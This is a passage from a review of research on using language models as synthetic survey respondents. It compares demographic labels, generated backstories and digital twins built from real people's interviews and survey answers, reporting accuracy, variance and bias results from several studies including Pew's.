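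The abstract reports improvements of up to 18% in matching human response distributions and 27% in consistency. The paper later gives the same two figures in comparing careful matching with random matching, though most readers of the abstract would take them to be gains over labels. With Llama on Wave 34, the distance was 0.270 under random matching and 0.227 under greedy matching, a reduction of about 16%. The error in the correlations between questions fell from 1.362 to 1.070, or about 21%. The results come near 18% and 27% only when each difference is divided by the smaller number in its pair.

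Random matching attaches a respondent's labels to a story about someone else, so a prompt might describe a retired farmer and then give the labels of a 25-year-old student. Its distance of 0.270 is worse than either label format alone. The comparison is therefore evidence that a mismatched story does harm, but little evidence of how much a well-matched one helps. With Mixtral, careful matching improved the distance from 0.274 to 0.247, but random matching gave correlations slightly closer to the human ones.

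Stories reduced the distance in every racial and age group that Moon and colleagues examined on Wave 34, but large differences between groups remained. The distance was 0.233 for White respondents and 0.311 for everyone else, and 0.200 for people under 50 and 0.303 for those aged 65 or over. It fell most for the youngest group, which the labels already represented best. Moon and colleagues suggest that smaller groups have fewer suitable stories to choose from, so their matches are poorer.

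### Answering as a member or as an outsider

As the work on misportrayed identity groups found, a label can elicit the way outsiders see a group. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*. They call a persona's binding deep if the model answers as a member of the group would, and shallow if it answers as an outsider imagines a member would. Ordinary opinion questions often can't be used to distinguish the two, because a Democrat's stereotype of a Republican may be right about taxes. Questions about how each party sees the other work better, since people judge their own side and their opponents very differently.

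Kang and colleagues expected deep binding to require longer stories. They replaced Anthology's single question with an interview, using questions from the American Voices Project, a US oral history collection. A base model answered each question with its earlier answers in the prompt. The stories averaged about 2,500 tokens, roughly five times the length of Anthology's.

Base models tend to contradict themselves or go off topic in text that long. A narrator who was born in California and works in another state might claim to have always lived in that other state, or the text might break into computer code. An instruction-tuned model therefore serves as a critic, rejecting any answer that contradicts the story or contains stray material, and the base model generates a new one. The critic doesn't judge the narrator's opinions. Moon and colleagues had relied on people to check for such faults,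 and automating the check allowed Kang and colleagues to produce about 40,000 stories.

Their main test was a 2022 Pew survey, Wave 110, in which Democrats and Republicans rated both parties' members on traits such as morality and intelligence. The hostility gap is the difference between how a party's own members rate it and how its opponents do. These are the results for Mistral-Small, a base model with 24 billion parameters, alongside one method that used GPT-4o:

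| | Distance, Democrats | Distance, Republicans | Hostility gap, Democrats | Hostility gap, Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, question and answer | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.048 | 0.122 |
| Labels, second person | 0.154 | 0.156 | 0.444 | 0.390 |
| Anthology stories | 0.103 | 0.137 | 0.996 | 1.005 |
| Interview stories | 0.080 | 0.136 | 1.016 | 1.072 |
| Expert reflections (GPT-4o) | 0.155 | 0.146 | 1.262 | 1.489 |
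| Humans | | | 1.630 | 1.606 |

With question-and-answer labels, the synthetic parties show hardly any hostility toward each other. Interview stories raise the hostility gap to about 1.0, still well short of the 1.6 among humans. The shorter Anthology stories had already produced most of that improvement, and the extra length barely changed the distance for Republicans. With two Qwen models, the shorter stories matched Republicans better (a distance of 0.083 compared with 0.140 in Qwen2.5-72B).

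The last method in the table was originally built on interviews with real people, but Kang and colleagues gave it generated stories. Model "experts", such as a psychologist and a political scientist, first write reflections on the narrator, and GPT-4o then reasons from these to an answer. This method produced the hostility gaps closest to the human ones, but its synthetic respondents varied far too little within each party. Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, divides the difference between two groups by the spread within them. For the Democratic gap, it was 2.208 among humans and 3.632 with expert reflections, which implies the spread was less than half the human one. The model rarely chose extreme answers such as "a lot more immoral".

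The interview stories had the opposite fault, with a Cohen's d of 0.995 that implies a spread about 40% larger than in the human sample. The two methods also used different kinds of model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reflections from that of instruction tuning.

Another test measured how personas expected the opposing party to rate them. People tend to expect harsher ratings than they receive. With labels, Llama-3.1-70B's personas expected kinder ratings than they received. With interview stories, they expected harsher ratings, as people do, and the gap among Republicans was 1.006, compared with 1.182 in the human data. This is some of the best evidence for deep binding, because strengthening the labels' effect would only have made the result worse. On a third subject, whether the parties would subvert democracy, labels did nearly as well as stories in Qwen2-72B.

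Kang and colleagues varied features of the stories one at a time with Mistral-Small to find out which mattered. Increasing the number of stories from 2,500 to 41,000 brought the answers closer to the human ones, especially for Democrats. So did lengthening the interviews from one question to ten, which increased the average story from 598 words to 2,107. Using the critic to improve consistency reduced the distance from the human answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. Part of the benefit of a better story may therefore come from removing contradictions and nonsense that would confuse any reader.

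The stories also did well in experiments involving money. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) simulated two games that political scientists use to measure partisan favouritism. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum with another. In the trust game, one player sends money, which is tripled, and the recipient decides how much to return. The researchers compared interview stories with three label formats, using three base models and the results of four human experiments.

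In the reported results, stories came closest to the human level of favouritism in 21 of 24 comparisons across models, experiments and parties. The three exceptions all involved Mistral-Small. In one dictator game, human Republicans gave their own side 0.65 more on average, while the models gave 0.11 to 0.30 more with labels and 0.58 to 0.73 more with stories. These are differences between group averages, so they don't show that any story predicts what its matched respondent would do.

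### A public library of stories

In July 2026, another Berkeley team, including two of Anthology's developers, turned the method into a website, described in *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh et al., 2026). A user writes a survey, chooses the demographics and a model, and runs the questions on a library of 34,907 stories. If the library lacks an attribute, such as marital status, the program asks the model about it after each story and stores the estimated probabilities. The program can either pick the stories that best fit a description or fill quotas for each combination of traits, though quotas are currently limited to 50 respondents.

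Yu and colleagues also reran the three surveys from the original Anthology paper with a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. With greedy matching, the stories' distances were 0.147, 0.218 and 0.139, compared with 0.235, 0.346 and 0.180 for the better label format on each survey. These improvements of 23 to 37% are far larger than those in 2024. On the first two surveys, labels did about as well with this small model as with the 70-billion-parameter one, so the better results probably come from the longer interview stories and the bigger library. The correlations between questions improved less consistently. On Wave 99, greedily matched stories did worse on correlations than a plain biography, while stories matched one-to-one did better.

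The site's other test used captions from the New Yorker's cartoon contest. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 20 choices for each of 49 contests, either with stories or with short demographic descriptions. On average, it chose the caption people preferred 59.8% of the time with stories and 52.0% with demographic descriptions. The gain is modest, but it suggests that backstories can help an instruction-tuned model, which Moon and colleagues had ruled out.

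### When an assistant writes the persona

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion about personas that models write. Their first version described people sampled from US Census data only by facts such as age, sex, race and state. In the second, a model added details such as income and occupation from fixed lists. In the third, it added open-ended details, including politics and leisure, and in the last it wrote a free description of the person. They generated about a million personas using six open models and had them vote in presidential elections.

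The more of the persona the model wrote, the further the simulated election results moved from the real ones. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered for them, personas containing only census facts gave results closest to the actual 2024 vote. With free-form descriptions, the Democrats won every state. The results also drifted left for 2016 and 2020, although the models' training text presumably included those outcomes. The drift persisted when one model wrote the personas and another answered, and asking for neutrality made no substantial difference.

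Outside politics, the personas increasingly preferred environmentally friendly cars, humanities degrees, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to those questions, so they could show that the preferences drifted but not how inaccurate they became. One possible cause is that the descriptions became more positive as the model wrote more, often mentioning love, pride, family and community but hardly ever hardship.

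Moon, Kang and colleagues replied in their 2026 paper. They accept that such personas are dangerous to rely on but blame instruction tuning, since Li and colleagues tested only models trained to be assistants. They call the problem the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average. Assistants leave out people's negative traits, so the personas they write exclude most actual people. As evidence, they show that instruction-tuned models predict the wording of Reddit posts much less well than their base models, with perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) typically 50 to 100% higher. Kang (2026) generalizes the argument in a dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models*, attributing much of the reported failure of simulated users to telling an assistant to play a role.

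The reply is plausible, since the cheerful narrators in Li and colleagues' study seem unlikely to mention having powdered milk for breakfast. But predicting Reddit posts is a different task from matching a survey. Li and colleagues also let the model invent each persona's politics, while Kang and colleagues match stories to real respondents by party and other traits, which prevents a left-leaning collection of stories from producing a left-leaning electorate. Better matching might therefore remove some of the drift, even if an assistant wrote the stories.

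Anthology's original recipe also requires a base model, and developers don't always publish one for their newest models. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, wanted to test Anthology on two recent models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, but no base version of either was available. When they asked the released versions to talk about themselves, the replies identified the speaker as an AI, so the researchers had to ask for the voice of "a randomly chosen adult living in the United States" instead.

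### What other groups found

Most independent tests have used AI assistants to write the stories. Moon and colleagues advise against this, but most researchers are likely to do it.

When testing MetaPersona, Ye and colleagues also tried first-person stories that a model had written from each respondent's demographic profile. Across the same three subjects and three models, the stories had a worse Wasserstein distance than labels alone in six of nine cases. With the stories, GPT-5.2 did worse on all three subjects, while DeepSeek-V3.2 improved on two. In one story, a Black woman in Oklahoma says she believes in education and would "rather be thoughtful than loud", which adds little to her labels except a flattering comment on each. On fake headlines, the stories increased GPT-5.2's overestimate of people's ability to spot fakes from 0.248 to 0.303, as one would expect if they made everybody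 sound more thoughtful.

Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write varied personas for a given group from its general knowledge. They compared the resulting answers with those from a prompt that stated only one attribute, such as "You are Male". They measured accuracy by total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for two distributions to match. The single-attribute prompt matched the survey answers more closely on four of five surveys. On Wave 29 of the Pew panel, for example, the distance was 0.130 with one attribute and 0.157 with the personas.

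In the same study, Lee and colleagues also wrote personas from real people's film reviews and shopping records, then had the model infer those people's demographics. These personas rarely beat basic labels, largely because the model assigned many of them to the wrong groups. Using the people's true demographics improved the results substantially. In a pilot, even the model's most confident inferences were right only 81% of the time. Matching in Anthology depends on the same kind of inference, and nobody can find the mistakes because the narrators are fictional.

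In a South Korean study, by contrast, adding written descriptions to personas reduced error on a national survey of media and AI use. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, used personas that combined demographics from official statistics with descriptions written by a Gemma model. About 8,000 of them answered questions from the survey. Removing the descriptions raised the average error across age and sex groups from 18.3 to 22.3 percentage points with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 15.1 to 22.1 with EXAONE, a Korean model. The descriptions covered hobbies and media tastes, so they were relevant to questions about YouTube and streaming. Kim and Cho note that a comparison with a different survey, of Seoul residents, found the opposite. Even with the descriptions, errors of 15 to 18 points are too large for most uses of a poll.

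Bang and colleagues tested whether a synthetic respondent gives the same answer twice, which the other tests had mostly ignored. For comparison, they had 622 Americans answer 14 political questions, and most answered them again ten days later. With Qwen, Anthology stories reproduced the human correlations between questions less accurately than labels did (an error of 1.87 compared with 1.65). With Gemma, the stories did much better (1.84 compared with 2.64). Two samples of real people differed by 1.10. This version of Anthology was at a disadvantage, though, because it used only about 400 short stories and didn't append the respondent's labels.

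The retest showed how stories can improve such scores merely by making answers more random. Labels tend to make synthetic respondents too ideologically consistent, so a persona's view on climate change predicts its view on veterans' care far too well. Any added randomness weakens these correlations and brings them closer to the human level. With Anthology stories, the answers were only about 60% as reliable as people's in both models. Among the humans, 8.1% of answers moved to the other side of the scale after ten days. With Qwen, 14.9% to 18.1% did so under the standard methods, including stories, so a study that surveyed the personas twice would have reported a false shift in opinion.

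Randomness probably doesn't explain all of the gains with base models. Moon and colleagues calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a person answers related questions and falls when answers become noisier. For Llama-3-70B on Wave 34, alpha rose from 0.681 with question-and-answer labels to 0.708 with greedily matched stories, closer to the human value of 0.784.

Bang and colleagues also tried life stories that the model wrote from each respondent's profile, this time keeping the labels in the prompt. They then lowered the temperature to 0.05, which made Qwen's answers about as repeatable as people's. The correlation error was 2.54 with labels alone and 2.29 with the stories added.

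## Using real people's answers and interviews instead

Instead of generating a fictional backstory, researchers can fill the persona with what a real person has told them, such as answers to a long questionnaire or an interview transcript. The resulting synthetic respondent is called a digital twin, and its answers are compared with that person's. The records can contain hundreds of facts about the person, so twins are the best available test of how much a richer description can improve synthetic answers.

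### Building and checking a twin

The researcher needs two sets of answers from each participant. The researcher puts one set in the prompt and leaves out the other, then asks the model the questions from the omitted set and compares its answers with the participant's.

Two retired teachers in Ohio with the same age, income and party would share one set of demographic labels, but their digital twins have different personas, so the researcher can check whether the twins disagree where the teachers do. The held-out questions used for this check must not repeat what is already in the prompt. If a persona includes a teacher's opposition to the death penalty, asking the twin about executing murderers mostly tests whether the model can read the prompt.

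In an influential early study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. AI twins based on these interviews then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. In the study's original results, as summarised in *Identity from the Outside* (2026), these twins were about 85% accurate, compared with about 70% for twins given only demographic labels.

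Park and colleagues had divided these percentages by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Suppose a participant answers 100 questions and, two weeks later, gives the same answer to 80 of them. If her twin matches 68 of her first answers, its raw accuracy is 68% and its scaled accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. The scaling is meant to avoid penalizing a model for failing to predict answers that the participant herself doesn't repeat.

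Scaling also flatters weak methods. Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and report the raw figures. The right-hand column divides each by the participants' own consistency, 79.5%:

| | Raw accuracy | Scaled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin: demographic labels | 60.4% | 76% |
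| Twin: short self-description by the participant | 59.7% | 75% |
| Twin: survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Twin: interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin: interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone gives a scaled score of 75% without using any information about individuals. Predictions from demographic labels score barely higher. Using interviews closes half the gap between the most-common-answer score and the participants' own consistency, and using interviews plus survey answers closes two thirds of it.

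A twin can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Someone who has a 90% chance of answering "yes" each time will repeat her answer only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a twin that always answers "yes" will match her 90% of the time. A scaled score of 92% can therefore leave more room for improvement than it seems to.

Even so, the gains over labels are large, and Park and colleagues had removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interviews. The combined twins also closed about half the gap between label-based twins and people on known distortions, such as too little variation and exaggerated links between attitudes. When the researchers trained a smaller open model on other participants' answers to the same questions, it reached 75.2% with the interviews and surveys but only 62.2% with demographics. Labels evidently contain too little information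 about individuals for training to compensate.

The extra detail did not reduce the error in economic games, in which participants made choices for real money. The average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with labels, and 0.21 when participants played again.

### Pew's twins of its own panel

Pew Research Center published a much less encouraging test in September 2026. It gave the twins much of the information it had collected over the years on members of its American Trends Panel. The standard profile covered age, education, race, gender, party, marital status, children, income, county, religious attendance, disability, military service, union membership, ideology, and how the person had voted in 2022 and 2024. Pew then added 71 items from a 2025 political survey. Some were broad, such as whether most people can be trusted, and others concerned specific issues, including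 transgender athletes and cuts to Social Security.

In addition, GPT-5.1 wrote an "expert reflection" on each person, a technique Kang and colleagues had tried on generated backstories.

Pew tried to match the real survey as closely as possible. Each twin answered one question at a time, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt. It got the questions and options in the same order as its human counterpart, and in Spanish if the person had taken the survey in Spanish. Claude Opus 4.6 answered for 6,700 panel members in a January survey, 3,398 in a March one and 4,981 in an April one.

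Smith reports that the twins' results were off by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. An error of that size would change an answer given by 40% of people to 28% or 52%. For comparison, a simple random sample of 3,398 people has a margin of sampling error of at most 1.7 points.

The twins were especially inaccurate for Republicans, even though the personas included party, ideology and past votes. In April, 69% of Republicans in the human survey approved of Donald Trump, compared with 88% in the synthetic one. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, also found that twins tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

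Pew Research Center also found that twins' answers were much less varied than the public's. On 47% of the questions, there was at least one option that no twins picked, which never happened with the human respondents. Asked whether the United States or China gains more from their trade, 98% of twins chose China, compared with 42% of people. Another 24% of people thought both countries gained equally, and 19% weren't sure.

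Some of the missing variety was in facts that a profile of attitudes couldn't supply. About 7% of Americans sleep four hours or less, or ten hours or more, but none of the twins did. The model has to guess at facts like these, and it guesses something ordinary for almost everyone. The same thing happened with opinions on trade, which is more worrying because the personas contained a lot of political information.

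Personas also go out of date, because a person's answers about Social Security in 2025 don't show what she thinks of this spring's news. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), Trump's approval among real people fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the twins' figure was 46% both times. People had last given him a rating that high in early 2025. The twins matched Democrats closely in both months, so the error came mostly from missing a decline among Republicans. Pew found such failures especially common, though not universal, for events after the model's training data ended.

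### The same people with a different model

If a detailed persona determined the answers, it wouldn't matter much which model read it. Pew Research Center tested this by running the January survey again with GPT-5.1. The average error was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Opus, but the two sets of twins would have made very different news stories:

| | People | Opus 4.6 twins | GPT-5.1 twins |
|---|---|---|---|
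| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| Their side in politics has been losing more than winning | 63% | 63% | 100% |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| 2024 Trump voters who approve of him very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |

GPT tended to pick the ends of a scale and Opus the middle, largely regardless of the subject. In both models' answers, nearly everyone was concerned about the price of gasoline, compared with 68% of real people. Most were "very concerned" in GPT's answers and "somewhat concerned" in Opus's. 74% of real Republicans viewed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, favourably. The figure was 85% in Opus's answers, while in GPT's, 63% of Republicans viewed him unfavourably.

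The models succeeded on almost entirely different questions, with no pattern a researcher could use to decide which model to trust on a new question. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists only 23 questions on which at least one model came within five points on average.

The abortion question also shows that a model can have a lower average error and still get the majority view wrong. The survey offered four options, from legal in all cases to illegal in all cases. The average gap from the public across the four was 10.5 points for Opus and 10 for GPT, but only Opus got the majority right. Most of Opus's error came from leaving out people with firm views. None of its twins said abortion should be illegal in all cases, a position held by 11% of Americans.

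### What five hundred answers add to fourteen

Measuring what the extra detail contributes requires running the same twins with and without it. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started from a public dataset in which some 2,000 Americans had each answered over 500 questions, including 14 on demographics, 279 on personality and 85 on cognitive ability. They invited these people back for 19 new studies on subjects from privacy to political donations, and preregistered 164 outcomes. Much of the material was new, so the results couldn't have been in the model's training text.

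The full persona contained everything a participant had answered, about 128,000 characters. Peng and colleagues compared it with a persona containing only the 14 demographic items and an "empty" persona that was the same for everybody. The model was GPT-4.1:

| | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
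| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's length. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 for a person who answered 5 scores 0.833. About 500 extra answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

The correlation improved more clearly. Peng and colleagues explain how that can happen, using an example of two people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographics might both answer 3, while twins with full personas might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off in both cases, but only the full personas put the two people in the right order.

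Detail therefore helps a model rank people more than it helps it predict their actual answers. The ranking is still poor, since a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to about 4% of the variance in people's answers. The twins' averages were also off by 0.352 standard deviations, so asking eight or ten randomly chosen people would estimate the average roughly as well.

Demographics alone produced most of the effect of the full personas. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed by 0.132 from those of demographics-only twins and by 0.252 from those of real people. They were also closer to the answers given with an empty persona (0.175) than to those of the people the twins were based on. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

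Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the original dataset, but ordinary GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 gave the best overall results, with a correlation of 0.232. A summary of about 13,000 characters, roughly a tenth the length of the full record, worked nearly as well.

For research on values, the pattern of errors matters as much as their size. Correlations were lower on political outcomes and on those where one answer looks more respectable than another. Compared with their human counterparts' answers, the twins' answers rated people as fairer and more trustworthy, and expressed more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. The twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. Giving the model hundreds of each person's answers had not removed the biases that critics had found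 in simpler personas.

These results seem hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' gain of nine to twelve points. The difference is partly due to scoring. In their original study, Park and colleagues calculated correlations across questions for each participant, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated them across participants for each question. A twin can score well across questions just by reproducing what nearly everybody approves or disapproves of. But the raw accuracies in Park and colleagues' newer version, which don't have that problem, still show a clear gain.

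Part of the explanation is probably how closely the records matched the test. Park and colleagues' participants had talked for two hours about their families, work and opinions, and the General Social Survey covers much the same topics. Answers to a personality test are less informative about whether someone would accept a hiring algorithm. The gain also vanished in Park and colleagues' own study when the task changed to economic games. The newer model may also have helped, although switching from GPT-4.1 to later models had not helped Peng and colleagues.

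### Interviews against a single guess

Researchers at Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for surveys, studied whether interviews improve a sample's overall distribution. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, 996 Americans answered questions about politics and consumer products and gave longer accounts to an AI interviewer. The researchers then simulated the survey with increasingly detailed personas. For the baseline, they used no personas and asked the model what share of the public would choose each answer.

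The single guess was the most accurate. Simulating 996 people from demographic labels roughly tripled the error, because the personas gave the stereotypical answer for their group. Adding the interview transcripts halved the loss of variation, but the results were still worse than the baseline. Pew also notes that asking a model for overall percentages is generally more accurate than building them up from individuals, but it chose twins because overall estimates can't be broken down consistently by age, party or race.

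Asking each persona for a probability for every option, instead of one forced choice, reduced the error by 35 to 48%, which was a bigger improvement than the interviews had made. Adjusting the results statistically to match the population did not remove the remaining error, and no method was as accurate as a second sample of people. The method that was worst at reproducing the distribution of answers was also among the best at identifying the most popular one, so a vendor that advertises only how often it identifies the most popular answer could be selling the method that reproduces the distribution worst.

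### Which records are worth having

The earlier comparison by Lee and colleagues showed that film reviews and shopping records rarely produce better personas than a single demographic label. Answers to a different survey mostly didn't either, even though they concern opinions. On a Pew survey about gender, personas built from General Social Survey answers were farther from the human results (a total variation distance of 0.149) than personas built from a single label (0.130).

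Results improved when Lee and colleagues built the personas from the same survey they were predicting. They split the General Social Survey's questions into two parts, wrote personas from one part and the respondents' true demographics, and simulated answers to the other part. These personas beat a single label once they drew on at least 40% of the questions. With 80%, the distances in three runs were 0.111, 0.139 and 0.153, against 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169 for the label. Small groups benefited most. This method is useful for filling gaps in a survey, but the researcher must already have asked the respondents most of the questions.

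A model might also use such answers in a shallow way, because many questionnaires ask nearly the same thing several times. A person who intends to use a self-driving car in the future will probably also say that she plans to use one when it becomes available. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, measured how much of the models' success this repetition could explain. They gave three recent models 20, 50 or 80% of each person's answers to surveys about automated cars and light electric vehicles. For comparison, they used a simple program that picks the possible answer closest in meaning to one the person has already given.

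The models usually did better than the program. On a scale of agreement with people where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.54 to 0.62 with half the answers known, in a check on 100 respondents. The better version of the program scored 0.41 on the car survey and 0.38 on the electric vehicle survey. Raising the share of known answers from 20% to 50% helped the models on both surveys. Going from 50% to 80% produced a statistically clear improvement only for Gemini 3.7 Flash on the electric vehicle survey.

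The electric vehicle survey is the better guide to new research because its data aren't public, whereas the models could have been trained on the public car data. Given only a fifth of each person's answers to the electric vehicle survey, none of the three models did significantly better than the sentence-matching program.

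## How the model turns a description into an answer

Digital twins built from hundreds of a person's answers still tended to give the ordinary answer for someone like that person. The earlier formula split the variance of answers into a part that labels predict and a spread among people who share them. A single answer splits in the same way. Person i's answer to a survey question is

y_i = f(x_i) + e_i

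where x_i is everything in the persona, f(x_i) is the average answer of all the people who fit that description, and e_i is how far this particular person departs from the average. The last term covers whatever the persona leaves out, such as a dishonest landlord, a religious aunt or a misread question.

Suppose a hundred retired women in small Polish towns rate, from 0 to 10, how far most people can be trusted. They average 4, but a few say 0 and a few say 8. A model that answers 4 for every woman gets the group's average right. If it also gets the averages right for Danish students and Greek farmers, it will rank the groups correctly and miss only the disagreement within each one. A faithful synthetic respondent would be more like another woman from the group, who has her own reasons for saying 2 or 7.

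### Fourteen thousand matched respondents

Suchecki and Florès measured both parts of the equation, for real people and for models. They used 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts from a participant's survey record: country, nine circumstances such as age, health and how comfortable their income felt, and 21 personal values, such as how much it mattered to them to follow rules or care for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions on subjects including trust, politics, immigration, climate and religion. Each question went to the model in a separate call, so the model couldn't match its answer to earlier ones.

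For each question, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted the answers from the 31 facts and checked it on people they had left out of the fitting. They did this for the human answers and for each model's. In the table, 1 is the total variance of the human answers, and the figures are averages over the 15 questions:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the persona predicts | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
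| Variance left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Predictable share of own variance | 19% | 70% | 73% |

These personas explain a fifth of the variation in people's answers, more than bare demographic labels usually do (often under 10%). The other four fifths is individual variation, and most of it is missing from the synthetic answers. The part that the personas predict is also too large, at 3.2 times its human size for Gemini and 2.4 times for GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination.

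The two errors partly cancel in the total variance. Gemini's answers had 87% of the human variance, so a researcher who checked only their spread would see little wrong. On whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's answers varied far more than people's, and the variation predicted by the persona was larger than all the variation among real people. On interest in politics, the synthetic answers varied less than people's. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 88.6% of personas, compared with 33.2% of people. A fifth of people said they were not at all interested, but almost no synthetic respondents did.

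Human answers contain measurement error, which makes people look less predictable than they are. Suchecki and Florès calculated how much error it would take to explain the gap in predictability between people and GPT-5-mini. On a typical question, more than three quarters of the variation in people's answers would have to be noise, which is hard to believe of an established survey.

The models' answers correlated only weakly with the matched person's (0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini), which is poor for a digital twin but not a fault in a simulated population. Even two real people with identical personas would give answers that correlate at only about 0.19, because they would share only what the persona predicts. The regression fitted to human answers reached 0.44, close to the best possible prediction from the persona. The models fell between these two figures, so they matched the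 real person better than someone else with the same persona would, but less well than the persona allows.

The synthetic respondents followed the typical answer for a profile more closely (0.59 and 0.55) than real people do (0.44), but the models' typical answers differed from the human ones. Their averages were off by 0.44 and 0.50 human standard deviations, usually in the same direction for both models. The synthetic respondents were more worried about climate change than real people, more confident about taking part in politics, and less inclined to think children should learn obedience. The models differed on trust, with Gemini's respondents more suspicious than people and GPT-5-mini's more trusting. The models reproduced the order of the groups best, but on many of these questions they were not right even on average.

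Asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't reproduce the differences between individuals who fit the same persona. GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 of the personas, and all three answers were identical in 57.9% of cases. The variation between repeats was 0.098, about 12% of the 0.808 variation among people that the persona doesn't explain. Differences between people also mostly persist (a woman who distrusts strangers will usually still distrust them next week), whereas a difference between two calls to the model doesn't help predict the third.

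### Which facts carry the weight

Suchecki and Florès measured which facts mattered by adding them to the regression one at a time, in many random orders, and averaging how much each improved the prediction. For people, personal values accounted for 37% of the predictable part, country for 32% and circumstances for 31%. For GPT-5-mini, values accounted for 70%, country for 9% and circumstances for 21%. Gemini's shares for values and country were between those of people and GPT-5-mini.

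The models gave particular weight to facts that resembled the question. These are the shares of the predictable part that came from a single value:

| Question | Value in the persona | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal responsibility for reducing climate change | Caring for nature | 24.9% | 53.5% | 62.4% |
| Government should reduce income differences | Equal treatment | 14.1% | 47.6% | 67.0% |
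| Children should learn obedience | Following rules | 10.4% | 39.1% | 67.3% |

Among people, country predicted the answers to all three questions better than the matching value did. Many people who care about nature don't feel responsible for the climate, perhaps because they blame industry or have never connected the two, though most of us would guess that a stranger who cares about nature does feel responsible. Suchecki and Florès compare the model to a judge who estimates something from a few clues and applies the same rule every time. The model gives some clues far too much weight, but it doesn't use fewer clues than the human data would justify, since the predictable part was slightly more spread out across facts for the models than for people.

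A regression can show only that certain facts correlate with the answers. To test whether GPT-5-mini relied on them, the researchers withheld the three facts that had mattered most for each question and had the model answer again for 1,000 personas. In one version they deleted the lines, and in the other they replaced the values with "not recorded", which kept the prompt about the same length. The predictable part of the answers fell from 0.427 to 0.230 with deletion and to 0.219 with "not recorded", so the model did rely on those facts, and the shorter prompt did not cause the drop.

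When the strongest facts were removed, the answers bunched together, and the share going to the most common option rose from 45% to 55%. The remaining facts gained weight, which made up for 14 to 19% of what was lost. In an earlier run that removed only the strongest fact, the second strongest took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. The effect varied by subject. On life satisfaction, only about a tenth of the predictable part remained after income, health and main activity were removed, while on immigration the predictable part grew. A researcher who leaves an important attribute out of a persona can't tell from the answers that it is missing, because they look as firm as ever.

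Some of this could depend on how Suchecki and Florès built the prompt. They always put country first and the values last, right before the question, and they never varied the order of the answer options. Wang's smaller models relied heavily on the country's name, so I would not assume that country always matters this little.

All the prompts were in English, including those for Polish and Greek respondents, and they described each person as a "consumer" even when the question was about politics. The study covers only two models, and the repeat and withholding experiments used only GPT-5-mini. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, though the findings are hardly favorable to such samples.

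### Opinions that fit together too well

When a model understates individual variation, it also makes answers to different questions more correlated. Suppose the same facts in a persona account for 20% of the variance in answers to each of two questions, and the remaining individual variation is unrelated across the two. The answers will correlate at 0.2. If a model shrinks the individual variance from 0.8 to 0.2, the correlation rises to 0.5 (0.2 out of a new total of 0.4), even though the variance explained by the persona hasn't changed.

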